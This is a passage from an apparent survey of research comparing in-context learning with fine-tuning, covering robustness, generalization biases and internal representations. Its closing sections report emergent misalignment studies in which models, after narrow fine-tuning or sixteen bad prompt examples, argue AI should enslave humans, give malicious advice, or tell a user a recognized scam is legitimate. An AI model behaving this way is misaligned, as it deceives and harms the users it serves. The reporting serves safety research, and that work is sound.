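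The choice of checkpoint could also reverse the result. For the largest model with RTE examples, fine-tuning was 2 points behind in-context learning under one selection rule and 6 points ahead under the other. Choosing the checkpoint by its HANS score gives fine-tuning information about the test that in-context learning doesn't get. Mosbach and colleagues concede that having a large labeled test set is unrealistic, but they found that a small one can be enough. For the 13-billion-parameter model, scores on 50 random out-of-distribution examples correlated at 0.99 with scores on the full set.

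Choosing on HANS also has a drawback. With MNLI examples, it put the largest fine-tuned model 10 points ahead of the prompted one on HANS but 10 points behind on ordinary MNLI pairs. With the other rule, fine-tuning matched prompting on HANS and was 6 points behind on MNLI.

The results behind these averages varied widely with the choice of examples, for both prompting and fine-tuning. Only four of the ten sets of MNLI examples gave the largest prompted model good results on HANS, and the best set reached 72.3%. A third dataset, about whether two questions mean the same thing, was not very informative because most models did worse than a rule that always gives the more common answer.

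Out-of-distribution performance can change late in training. In some runs with the 13-billion-parameter model and 128 examples, it changed sharply after 75 steps, around the 19th pass over the data. But longer training did not always help, since models trained on MNLI typically did poorly on HANS at the final checkpoint. Mosbach and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bandel and colleagues in which an older type of language model did well on HANS after enough training.

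More training examples improved the larger models' HANS scores but left the smallest models' scores low. This result can be consistent with the finding that more examples made GPT models less robust. HANS scores measure accuracy on new data, whereas the GPT study measured effective robustness, which can fall even as that accuracy rises.

Mosbach and colleagues repeated the RTE test with Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. With checkpoints chosen on the same source, fine-tuning matched in-context learning at one size and beat it by 2 to 8 points at the other four. In the OPT models, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning. These results show that fine-tuned models can learn more than a spurious cue, even from 16 examples. They don't establish that fine-tuning is more robust in general, and Ghosh and colleagues later found that the two methods tied on altered artificial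 grammars.

### Tasks with a hidden shortcut

A regularity in the examples can also be useful. Yin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, built tasks in which an unstated pattern makes the answer easier to find, as in this expression:

$$(4+3)+(2-7+5)\times(9-4+6)=7$$

The second bracket is zero in every example, so a model that learns this can ignore the third bracket and just add 4 and 3. In the other tasks, the model had to predict the output of a program in which some functions have no effect, decide whether two cities are connected when most of the listed connections don't matter, and evaluate logical expressions with parts it can skip.

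They tested seven models with about 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning used 1,600 examples, while in-context learning used at most 32. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy was:

| Task | No examples | Fine-tuning | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 27.3% | 74.7% | 59.3% |
| Program output | 37.0% | 48.9% | 62.6% |
| City connections | 36.3% | 48.5% | 66.3% |
| Logical expressions | 58.5% | 56.5% | 68.4% |

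In-context learning did better than fine-tuning on three of the four tasks, with a fiftieth of the examples. On arithmetic, fine-tuning led by 21 to 40 points in four of the seven models, including Yi-6B, although Yin and colleagues describe its advantage as slight and limited to the Qwen models.

The comparison has a serious weakness, because fine-tuning made only one pass over its examples. Yin and colleagues respond with the training curve of one model, Qwen1.5-1.8B, whose loss and average accuracy leveled off after about 100 of the 200 steps. But the learning rate was falling for most of that time, which flattens a curve by itself. A plateau within the first pass is also weak evidence about what would happen by the tenth or twentieth pass. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning usually needed many more passes, and some of the OPT runs changed sharply around the 19th pass.

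Other scores suggest that training sometimes went wrong. On logical expressions, where the only answers are true and false, Qwen1.5-7B scored 71.9% without examples but 41.7% after fine-tuning, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. Failing to notice a shortcut would not explain this drop. The type of fine-tuning also made a large difference. On arithmetic, Qwen1.5-1.8B scored 89.9% after full fine-tuning, 63.4% with examples in its prompt, and 46.5% after LoRA, so a comparison with LoRA alone would have favored in-context learning.

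Yin and colleagues also tested Qwen1.5-1.8B on problems outside the range of the examples, for instance in the number of terms. The table gives its accuracy on the usual and the new problems:

| Task | Fine-tuning, usual | Fine-tuning, new | In context, usual | In context, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 89.9% | 32.1% | 63.4% | 34.5% |
| Program output | 53.7% | 34.2% | 58.2% | 44.2% |
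| City connections | 21.3% | 0.1% | 35.6% | 12.3% |
| Logical expressions | 66.3% | 0.1% | 68.1% | 24.7% |

In-context learning was more accurate on the new problems in every task, but both methods lost a lot of accuracy. On arithmetic, both ended up close to the 27.5% that Yin and colleagues report for the model without examples. The fine-tuned model scored 0.1% on questions with two possible answers, which suggests that it had mostly stopped giving valid answers. Even when its training examples also came from the new range, it scored only 12.4% on logical expressions, while in-context learning scored 71.4%. Part of what looks like poor generalization is probably a failure of this particular fine-tuning.

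Another test used problems that look the same but lack the shortcut, for example because the second bracket equals −1. Yin and colleagues report that in-context learning did better on these too, so the prompted models had apparently not just learned to skip part of the expression.

They attribute in-context learning's success to its changing how the model computes its answer more than fine-tuning does. In GPT-Neo-1.3B on the arithmetic task, they ranked the attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, by how much disrupting each one changed the output. With examples in the prompt, five of the top six heads differed from the original model's, compared with one after fine-tuning. This is weak support for the explanation, because it comes from one model and one task, and because fine-tuning can change what a head does without changing its rank.

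### Fine-tuning on prompts that contain examples

In fine-tuning, some researchers put worked examples in every training prompt, so that the model learns the task and also practices using examples.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, first tested ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B on 2,000 to 6,000 examples. When the test data differed from the training data, the results depended on the kind of task. In classification, the fine-tuned model did about as well as the original model with a prompt at judging sentiment, and better at recognizing paraphrases and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It did worse at writing summaries and questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that a fixed set of labels is easy to carry over to new data, while a summary or a question can take many more forms. Models fine-tuned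 on classification could hardly write summaries or questions because they mostly answered with labels.

Putting one or two examples in each training prompt helped with the writing tasks. A model trained on summaries from the XSum dataset with one example per prompt did better on another dataset, PeerRead, than the ordinary fine-tuned model or the original model with examples in its prompt. On science questions, this kind of training beat ordinary fine-tuning but not the original model. It also changed the weights 7 to 20% less than ordinary fine-tuning did, which Yang and colleagues think may have preserved more of the model's general ability.

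On classification tasks, fine-tuning with examples in the prompt did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model copied labels from the prompt, which contained every possible label, instead of working out the answer from the text. The training loss also stayed higher, which fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) found that the result depends on which examples the training prompts contain. They used LoRA to fine-tune four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, mainly on translation from English into German, Hindi, Tamil and Lithuanian. The test prompts contained five examples, which ranged from unrelated sentences to a paraphrase of the test sentence with the right translation.

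When the training prompts contained random examples, the models learned to ignore examples. In almost all of the 32 translation settings, accuracy hardly rose as the examples in the test prompt became more similar to the test sentence. When the prompt included a very similar example, these models did worse than models trained without examples, which did worse than the original models. Random examples rarely help with translating another sentence, so training did little to reinforce their use.

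Models trained with the most similar examples kept the ability to use them. But they were weaker when the test prompt contained nothing similar, and they sometimes copied from the prompt. Asked to translate "The list below contains adverse reactions seen in clinical trials" into Lithuanian, one model instead gave the Lithuanian for "Each tablet contains 121.3 mg lactose", an unrelated example from its prompt. Uzunoglu and colleagues found a similar weakness in models trained with relevant documents in their prompts.

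To test for copying, Malu and colleagues put a paraphrase of the test sentence in the prompt but shuffled the translations, so every example had the wrong translation. A model that relies on the examples most similar to the test sentence should follow the translation paired with the paraphrase. Models trained on similar examples were more likely to produce one of the other translations. No real prompt looks like this, and Malu and colleagues treat it as a stress test.

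Their remedy was to mix different kinds of examples in training. Half of the training prompts contained random examples, a quarter contained the most similar ones, and a quarter contained one similar example among random ones. In about a tenth of the prompts with all-random or all-similar examples, they replaced one example with a paraphrase of the training sentence and its correct translation. The resulting models made good use of related examples and stayed competitive without them. The mixture also did well in tests of writing database queries and turning requests in three languages into a formal notation.

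Malu and colleagues argue that a prompt should contain both related and unrelated examples, so that the model learns to tell them apart. Their own tests give little support for this part of their recipe, which also includes paraphrases. Mixing prompts of random examples with prompts of similar ones worked as well as the full recipe when the test examples had low or medium similarity. The full recipe did better at high similarity, but not once the paraphrases were removed, so this advantage seems to come from them. Some of the test prompts contained paraphrases made in the same way, which makes the advantage easier to achieve.

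They trained and tested models from 2023 and 2024, with at most five examples per prompt. The other four studies used models no newer than these, so the results don't show how the two methods compare in models from 2025 and 2026.

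## What patterns does each pick up from the same examples?

A set of examples usually fits more than one pattern. A prompted model and a fine-tuned model can therefore give the same answers on every example, and score equally well on new cases, while relying on different patterns. In the most closely matched comparison so far, the prompted model relied more on behaviors learned in pretraining, such as checking which of two numbers is larger. Fine-tuning made the model more confident and removed more detail from its activations. Some researchers suspect that this loss of detail makes fine-tuned models generalize narrowly, but the evidence so far is only a correlation.

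### Rules and exemplars

Suppose a model reads that a red triangle is "hib", a red square is "hib" and a blue square is "fep", and must then label a blue triangle. Color explains all three labels. Shape does not, because one square is "hib" and the other is "fep". A learner that looks for the simplest rule will therefore answer "fep". A learner that goes by similarity to the examples has no clear answer:

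| Example | Label | Shares with the blue triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | hib | shape |
| Red square | hib | nothing |
| Blue square | fep | color |

*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) builds a test on a distinction from cognitive psychology. Rule-based generalization uses the fewest features that explain the labels, while exemplar-based generalization uses overall similarity to known examples. The test is called partial exposure because the learner has seen triangles and blue things but never a blue triangle. When asked to label a blue triangle, an exemplar-based learner splits evenly between "hib" and "fep".

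A learner might also answer "fep" because it favors color over shape, whatever the examples show. The control for this leaves out the red square, so that color and shape explain the labels equally well. Putting the red square back rules out shape as an explanation, so a rule-based learner should answer "fep" more often. The change should not affect an exemplar-based learner, because a red square shares neither color nor shape with a blue triangle. If a hypothetical model answers "fep" 60% of the time without the red square and 85% with it, the 25-point difference measures how rule-based it is.

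Neither tendency is better in general. Rules carry over to new combinations of features, while similarity to examples copes better with rare exceptions.

### Small transformers and language models

*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta et al., 2022) applied the partial-exposure test to small transformers trained from scratch. The inputs were pairs of random vectors instead of colors and shapes, so neither feature had an advantage at the start.

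The models followed the rule every time in all ten runs when they learned the three combinations through training. When the examples were in the context instead, the models split evenly between the two labels, as an exemplar-based learner would. They were not guessing, because the context also contained a third label they could have chosen.

The difference is striking, but the two sets of models did not get matching data. One set trained directly on the three combinations for up to 200,000 steps. The other got twelve labeled examples in context, after practicing on other small classification problems. Chan and colleagues argue that this practice favored neither tendency, since either one solves the practice problems. But each practice question belonged to a class already in the context, so the models could always answer by finding the matching example, which may have encouraged them to rely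 on similarity.

The result also doesn't show that learning in the weights is always rule-based. Dasgupta and colleagues had found that standard neural networks, which learn by changing their weights, were mostly exemplar-based.

Chan and colleagues then gave the color-and-shape version to language models pretrained on web text, with the examples in the prompt. A 70-billion-parameter model was partly rule-based. It tended to go by color in the control, but it went more often by whichever feature the examples made the better predictor. In the sample prompts, the label that fits the rule is the less common one, so repeating the common label can't explain the shift. A 7-billion-parameter model was less rule-based, and a 1-billion-parameter model was almost purely exemplar-based.

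Chan and colleagues suggest that large models learn to look for rules in a context because natural language is full of them. In support, they trained a small transformer on sequences whose answers required the rule, and it became rule-based in context. This shows that training data can change the tendency, but it is weak evidence about natural language because the training sequences had the same form as the test. Making the small transformers larger did not make them more rule-based. Chan and colleagues did not train any of the pretrained models on the shapes, so their study does not show how fine-tuning would have compared.

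Large models still rely on similarity to the examples when they classify ordinary text. In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) compared three prompted language models with simple classifiers trained on the same examples, using six text-classification datasets. On average, the language models behaved more like a nearest-neighbor classifier than like logistic regression, which fits one boundary to all the examples. This held best when the examples were relevant to the test case. When they were not, the language models did better than both classifiers, probably because they could use knowledge from pretraining.

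### Two numbers and a meaningless label

Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave both methods the same examples in the same order. Each input was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, treated as a point on a grid. A straight line divided the grid, with points on one side labeled "Baz" and points on the other labeled "Rud". Both words are rare and unrelated to numbers, so the model had to learn how to use them from the examples.

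The main model was Llama3-8B. It was given up to 200 examples of each label, either in its prompt or through fine-tuning, and every fine-tuning run started from the original model. Confavreux and colleagues then tested it on all 10,000 points to draw a map of its answers.

The two methods learned at about the same speed, reached similar accuracy, and labeled nearly all their own examples correctly. But the maps looked different, especially with few examples.

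When the examples were in its prompt, the model tended to reuse labels for numbers it had already seen. If (30, 70) was labeled "Baz", the model was more likely to label other points "Baz" when their first number was 30 or their second was 70. It also tended to place the boundary near the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal, as if the task were to say which number is larger. Traces of both tendencies remained with 200 examples per label.

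A model can do fairly well by comparing the two numbers even when that is the wrong rule. Suppose the true line passes through the middle of the grid at 30 degrees to the axis of the first number. At (80, 72), the two rules disagree: the point is above the true line, which is at about 67 there, but below the diagonal, because 72 is less than 80. Such disagreements occur only between the two lines, in about 11% of the grid. A model that only compared the numbers would therefore score about 89%, and its accuracy would hardly show that it had missed the rule.

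To measure the habits, Confavreux and colleagues varied the angle of the line and fitted a straight boundary to the model's answers. In-context learning did best at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. The fitted boundary was too steep when the true angle was 30 degrees and too shallow when it was 60, so both errors were toward the diagonal. Fine-tuning also did better at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, but its boundary shifted less toward the diagonal.

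The pull toward the diagonal is better evidence that the methods differ than the high scores at 0 and 90 degrees are. Only one of the two numbers matters at those angles, which could make the task easier for any learner. The pull is also hard to describe as simply rule-based or exemplar-based. Comparing two numbers is a rule, but one the model learned in pretraining. Reusing the label of a familiar number relies on similarity, but in one feature at a time.

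Both habits also appeared in Qwen3-8B and in Gemma3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, although several newer or larger models learned the task less well than Llama3-8B. The habits were weaker when adjectives ordered from "Abysmal" to "Amazing" replaced the numbers. On a task that combined two lines, learning was slower and the angle mattered less.

The difference between the methods was clearest with few examples. On artificial grammars, by contrast, Ghosh and colleagues found the two methods' biases more alike when the models had only partly learned the language. The first study measures bias by the shape of a boundary and the second by which strings a model assigns high probability, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

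### Patterns in the order of the answers

A model can pick up a pattern in the order of the labels in its prompt. When Confavreux and colleagues strictly alternated the labels (Baz, Rud, Baz, Rud), Llama3-8B gave every point it was asked about the label that came next in the sequence, even if the prompt had already shown that point with the other label. This happened in all ten sets of examples they tried. Sequences with longer periods, such as eight, had little or no effect, and the same was true of shuffling a random order.

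Strict alternation is rare in real data, but someone balancing a prompt by hand could easily produce it. The model's answer is also defensible, since the alternation fits every example.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behavior in arithmetic. One prompt gives three sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, and then asks for 68 − 60. A model that continues the sequence answers 4, and one that calculates answers 8. The researchers tested OLMo3 models at many points in pretraining and compared the probabilities of the two answers. The 7-billion-parameter model usually continued the pattern, while the 32-billion-parameter model calculated more often.

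However, the larger model's behavior was unstable during pretraining. Its accuracy on this kind of problem was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady throughout. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

Fine-tuning results also varied between checkpoints when Wen and colleagues ran hidden-city and hidden-function tests like those of Treutlein and colleagues. Wen's group suspects that simple and general ways of solving a task compete for limited capacity inside the network, but this remains a conjecture.

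These swings are a reason for caution about all the studies of bias here. Llama3-8B is a single released checkpoint, and another from the same pretraining run might have had a weaker or stronger bias toward the diagonal. But the biases also appeared in other model families, so they are less likely to be an accident of one checkpoint.

### What happens to the activations

To see what the model retained about each input, Confavreux and colleagues used representational similarity analysis. They recorded the activations at the last token of every input, in every layer, and compared each pair of inputs by the cosine of the angle between their activations:

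$$S_{ij}=\frac{a_i\cdot a_j}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert a_j\rVert}$$

Here $a_i$ is the list of activations for input $i$. The cosine is −1 when the activations for two inputs point in opposite directions. With 10,000 inputs, each layer gives a table of 100 million values.

For example, suppose two "Baz" inputs have activations $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, and a "Rud" input has $(-2,1)$. The first coordinate tracks the label, and the second tracks something else, such as whether a number is even. The two "Baz" inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.6. If training shrinks the second coordinate from 1 to 0.1, their similarity rises to 0.995, and both point almost opposite to the "Rud" input. The label is still easy to read from the activations, but the other feature has nearly disappeared.

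In Llama3-8B, the early layers looked much the same under fine-tuning and in-context learning. By the middle layers, the fine-tuned model's activations had gathered in two opposite directions, one for each label, a pattern Confavreux and colleagues call representational collapse. With examples in the prompt, the activations stayed varied in every layer. The prompted model also represented the points in its prompt as similar to one another, even when their labels differed.

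Fine-tuning with LoRA reduced the collapse, though the result still looked more like full fine-tuning than in-context learning. Freezing the final matrix that turns activations into words did not prevent the collapse. Qwen3-8B showed the same contrast between the methods, and LoRA again reduced the collapse.

In an earlier study, *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) found a related difference on real questions. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, to compare models given five examples in the prompt with models fine-tuned by LoRA to about the same accuracy.

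The researchers grouped the last-token activations into clusters and checked whether the clusters matched the questions' subjects or their answer letters. They measured the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 when the match is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Model | Match with subject, early layers, five examples in prompt | Match with answer, late layers, five examples in prompt | Match with answer, late layers, fine-tuned |
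|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.82 | below 0.05 | about 0.25 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.63 | below 0.05 | about 0.20 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.72 | 0.35 to 0.40 | about 0.45 |

Without examples, the match with the subject stayed below 0.27, and fine-tuning had little effect on the early layers. So the prompt examples mainly sharpened the grouping by subject, and fine-tuning mainly the grouping by answer.

The high scores for subject may overstate what the model learned from the examples. MMLU provides only five examples per subject, so five-example prompts in the same subject would contain the same examples in different orders, and their activations could be similar partly because of this shared text. The late layers provide a better comparison, and there the two methods nearly converged in the 70-billion-parameter model. The contrast Confavreux and colleagues found in 8-billion-parameter models may therefore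 shrink in larger ones.

### Does the collapse cause narrow generalization?

Confavreux and colleagues suggest that collapse could explain why fine-tuning sometimes generalizes less well from few examples, and predict that collapse may also make a model worse at learning further tasks. This prediction is plausible, because a new task may depend on a feature that fine-tuning has suppressed.

Their experiment does not test this, because all the test points came from the same grid as the examples. On those points, the fine-tuned model was about as accurate as the prompted one. They acknowledge that their evidence linking representations to biases is only correlational.

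Collapse could also be a side effect of having the answer. Once a layer has classified a point as "Baz", later layers can lose the two numbers without changing the answer. The collapse kept growing after the fine-tuned model's accuracy had levelled off. If collapse were the main cause of narrow generalization, LoRA should help, but Mosbach and colleagues found that it did about as well as full fine-tuning on unfamiliar sentence pairs. They did not measure collapse, so this is only a weak objection.

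Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) come closest to an intervention in *IA2*. They found that prompted and fine-tuned models differ most in their middle layers, and asked whether fine-tuning would work better if the activations started closer to those of a prompted model. Their method works like context distillation, except that the model learns to reproduce its prompted activations instead of its prompted outputs. They then fine-tune the model as usual on the right answers.

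The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base with only four training examples, averaged over five sets of examples.

| Trained on | Tested on | In-context learning | Fine-tuning | Matching activations, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Film reviews | 85.4% | 65.2% | 90.4% |
| Film reviews | Financial news | 41.9% | 68.4% | 82.4% |
| Film reviews | Poems | 65.1% | 56.5% | 68.4% |
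| News (AG News) | News (AG News) | 30.0% | 27.9% | 31.8% |
| News (AG News) | News (BBC) | 28.8% | 31.8% | 27.9% |

Matching the activations before fine-tuning improved accuracy on six of the seven tests with data from a different source. It also usually brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy. But the results varied a lot between sets of examples, and the models had at most 4 billion parameters.

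The gain on film reviews was larger than on financial news or poems, so the method seems to improve learning from very few examples in general, rather than specifically the step from familiar to unfamiliar data. It also changes much more than the collapse, because the recorded activations contain whatever the model inferred from its prompt. Matching them too closely can reduce accuracy. When writing out answers to science questions, the model scored 35.0% after ordinary fine-tuning but 6.9% after matching the activations without the final fine-tuning.

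A direct test would change the collapse and keep the rest of the training as similar as possible. Researchers could fine-tune copies of one model on the same examples and add a penalty to the usual loss:

$$L=L_{\text{answers}}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\bigl(S_{ij}-S^0_{ij}\bigr)^2$$

$S^0_{ij}$ is the similarity of two inputs in a middle layer before fine-tuning, and a larger $\lambda$ keeps the similarities closer to their starting values. The researchers would then choose copies that are equally accurate on familiar data but differ in how far they have collapsed, and compare how well they handle unfamiliar data and learn a new task.

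The experiment would also need copies trained under a different limit, such as a penalty on how far the weights move, because almost any limit on training might reduce overfitting. If the less collapsed copies generalized better than these copies too, the collapse would probably be part of the cause of poor generalization. If they did no better, the collapse would more likely be a by-product of learning the labels.

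## Can a few examples override trained behavior, and how far does the change spread?

Sixteen examples in a prompt can make a model act against its training, and in some models the change spreads to subjects not covered in the examples. Fine-tuning on narrow data can also change behavior on subjects outside that data. We can't tell from published rates which method spreads a change further, because the studies used different models, examples and amounts of data. There is clearer evidence that models usually give up a false claim from their prompt when someone argues against it, but usually keep a plausible one they learned from thousands of training documents.

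A change in behavior has at least four properties, and a study that measures one may reveal little about the others:

- size, or how much the model changes on cases like the examples
- breadth, or how much it changes on other subjects
- firmness, or whether the change survives an argument or a contrary instruction
- persistence, or whether it lasts once the examples are gone

An instruction to answer in French, for instance, causes a large and broad change that ends as soon as someone deletes the instruction.

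### Labels with swapped meanings

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, ran an early flipped-label test on six two-label tasks, such as judging film reviews as positive or negative, with 16 examples per label. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a low score means the model followed the prompt. A model that is right 90% of the time with normal labels would score 10% if it followed the flipped ones perfectly.

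When all the labels in the prompt's examples were flipped, the average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so its answers matched the flipped labels about three quarters of the time. The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%. The accuracy of the GPT-3 models, which have up to 175 billion parameters, fell only to about chance, and that of small models barely changed. Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override what they learned about labels in pretraining.

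They also tested Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM, and its accuracy never fell below random guessing. But Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM when the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar". Tuning apparently improved the model's ability to learn new labels, but increased its reliance on the usual meanings of labels even more. Not every kind of tuning has this effect, since text-davinci-002 belongs to OpenAI's instruction-tuned InstructGPT family.

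Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disputed the claim about small models. They tested Llama, Llama-2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, with every number of examples that fit in the context window. Accuracy on flipped labels rose clearly above guessing, but the models stayed less certain of their answers than with normal labels. On film reviews, this gap was about three times as large in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 as in the 70-billion-parameter one. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first but made no difference once there were many examples.

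Kossen and colleagues concluded that examples in a prompt can't fully overcome preferences from pretraining, because the curves had leveled off. That may be too strong for later models with longer context windows, since Llama-2's window holds only about 4,000 tokens. In the Bayesian law, a curve can also level off at a low value because the flipped task has a low maximum, even when the prior no longer matters.

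Results from newer tests of small models conflict. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters up to eight examples with flipped labels and concluded that such models cannot flip their labels. His main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero, but this rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. Because the two labels always differ, no model could score above zero.

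In his other results, models partly followed the examples. With eight examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the flipped label for 52.6% of film reviews. Its accuracy on the true labels fell by 5 to 10 points with one example and by over 40 with eight, so it might have fallen further with sixteen. On tasks with three or four labels, it gave the flipped label only 21 to 27% of the time, no more often than it would have by guessing.

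*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model it tested learned flipped labels on some tasks. Two of these models have only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters and replace some or all of their attention with a fixed-size running memory. Larger models probably override the usual meanings of labels more readily, but there seems to be no sharp size threshold. None of these studies fine-tuned the same models on the same flipped labels. Kossen and colleagues mention earlier work by Gao and colleagues in which replacing the usual labels also made fine-tuning less accurate, so this resistance is not limited to prompts.

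### Broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Flipped labels test whether a model changes on the task in the examples, but fine-tuning can also change its behavior on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. On questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model argued that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. They named this emergent misalignment and also ran the experiment on open models.

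In the most informative control, the training data included a harmless purpose for the insecure code, such as teaching a class about security, and the broad misalignment did not appear. So insecure code alone is not enough to cause it, and the effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about whoever is answering.

Fine-tuning on other kinds of data has produced the effect too. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models separately on each of 13 datasets, then asked them the eight open-ended questions from the original study. Averaged over the models, 18% of the answers were misaligned after training on incorrect financial advice, and 0% after training on insecure code. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same training questions with good answers, and the controls showed almost no misalignment.

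The 0% came from different models, trained with LoRA for only one pass over the data, so it doesn't refute the GPT-4o result. But it means insecure code is an unreliable way to produce the effect, which matters when comparing fine-tuning with prompts.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment also varied across evaluation questions, and that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could predict how it would answer afterward. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, propose a way to identify which questions are at risk of misaligned answers. Before fine-tuning, they measure the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between the model's activations on a question and its average activations on the training prompts.

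Questions closer to the training data got more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues report results from each model's best layer and average the scores over groups of up to 20 questions, and both choices make the relationship look stronger than it would for single questions. Still, the correlation suggests that fine-tuning spreads a behavior beyond the training data, with less effect on questions farther from it.

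The format of the examples affects this distance. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as short programs and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The versions written as code produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. Most evaluation questions ask for advice or an opinion, so code examples are farther from them.

### Sixteen bad examples in a prompt

Betley and colleagues also put up to 256 insecure-code examples in GPT-4o's prompt and found no emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) did find it, using other examples and models.

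The researchers tested eleven models from the Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen families. Each prompt contained 16 questions with bad answers from a single field (medicine, personal finance or extreme sports). One answer recommended cryptocurrency instead of a savings account for a child's education. The model then answered one of 48 open-ended questions, excluding any from the same field as the examples. GPT-4o graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment, and incoherent answers did not count.

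In a second experiment, with nine of the models, the examples were common falsehoods from the TruthfulQA dataset, such as the claim that bulls hate the color red. The researchers removed any that could cause direct harm. They also repeated this experiment on four models with an added line telling the model to prioritize either safety or the context. The table shows how often those four models gave misaligned answers:

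| Model | Bad advice | Falsehoods | Falsehoods, safety first | Falsehoods, context first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.4% | 24.2% | 1.2% | 41.2% |
| Grok 4 | 6.4% | 7.7% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.6% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 0.0% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 15.1% |

(The paper gives the last model's rate with falsehoods as 3.4% in its figures and 4.5% in its tables.)

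Without examples in the prompt, the models gave no misaligned answers, apart from one unfriendly but legal suggestion from Gemini 3 Pro for keeping a neighbor off a lawn. The examples therefore caused the change. Afonin and colleagues summarize the rates with examples as 1% to 24%, but this range leaves out the lowest rates. Two Qwen models gave no misaligned answers after bad advice, and the confidence interval for Kimi K2 0905's rate included zero in both experiments.

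Two false statements, that not all positive numbers are positive and that a tinfoil hat picks up alien signals, were enough to make Gemini 3 Pro tell a user that "humans serve the algorithms". Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking gave such answers more often as the number of examples grew from 2 to 32.

The rate also depended on the kind of falsehood. With 16 examples, Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 32.6% for conspiracy theories and 3.1% for logical absurdities. Mixing in true answers lowered the rate sharply, to 7.9% when three quarters of the 16 examples were false and 1.6% when half were. Most real prompts would contain some correct material, so 24.2% is probably close to a worst case for prompts of this length.

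Afonin and colleagues made nine comparisons between a larger and a smaller model of the same family. The larger model had the higher rate of misaligned answers in five, the smaller one did in one, and the confidence intervals overlapped in three. This is weak support for the claim that larger models are more susceptible. In three of the five, Qwen3 Max had a rate of about 1% and a smaller Qwen model had a rate of zero. The method used for the intervals also gives a model with no misaligned answers an interval of zero to zero, although zero out of 480 independent answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. Google and xAI don't publish the sizes of their models, so their size order is inferred from product names such as Flash and Pro.

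### Are the models following a pattern?

Afonin and colleagues think that the models learned in training both to give safe answers and to continue the pattern in the context, and that these two goals come into conflict. Two thirds of the 264 reasoning traces they examined, all from misaligned answers, contained words such as "harm", "dangerous" or "reckless". In one trace, Gemini 3 Pro identified an email from a supposed Nigerian prince as a classic scam. It then told the user that the email sounded legitimate and advised sending the money quickly.

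An added instruction to put safety first lowered the rate in all four models, which fits this explanation. But such an instruction might work whatever the cause of the misalignment. The opposite instruction is a better test, and it raised the rate in three models and left Grok 4's about the same.

This might also explain why insecure code had no effect. Afonin and colleagues put 64 insecure-code examples in the prompts of four Gemini and Qwen models and found no misaligned answers. Qwen3 Max responded to "I have hangover help" with a Python program, so it continued the format of the examples but produced nothing harmful. Li and colleagues found that code is also a weak format for causing misalignment through fine-tuning. The failure with GPT-4o may therefore be due more to the choice of insecure code than to a general limit of in-context learning.

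### What a misalignment rate measures

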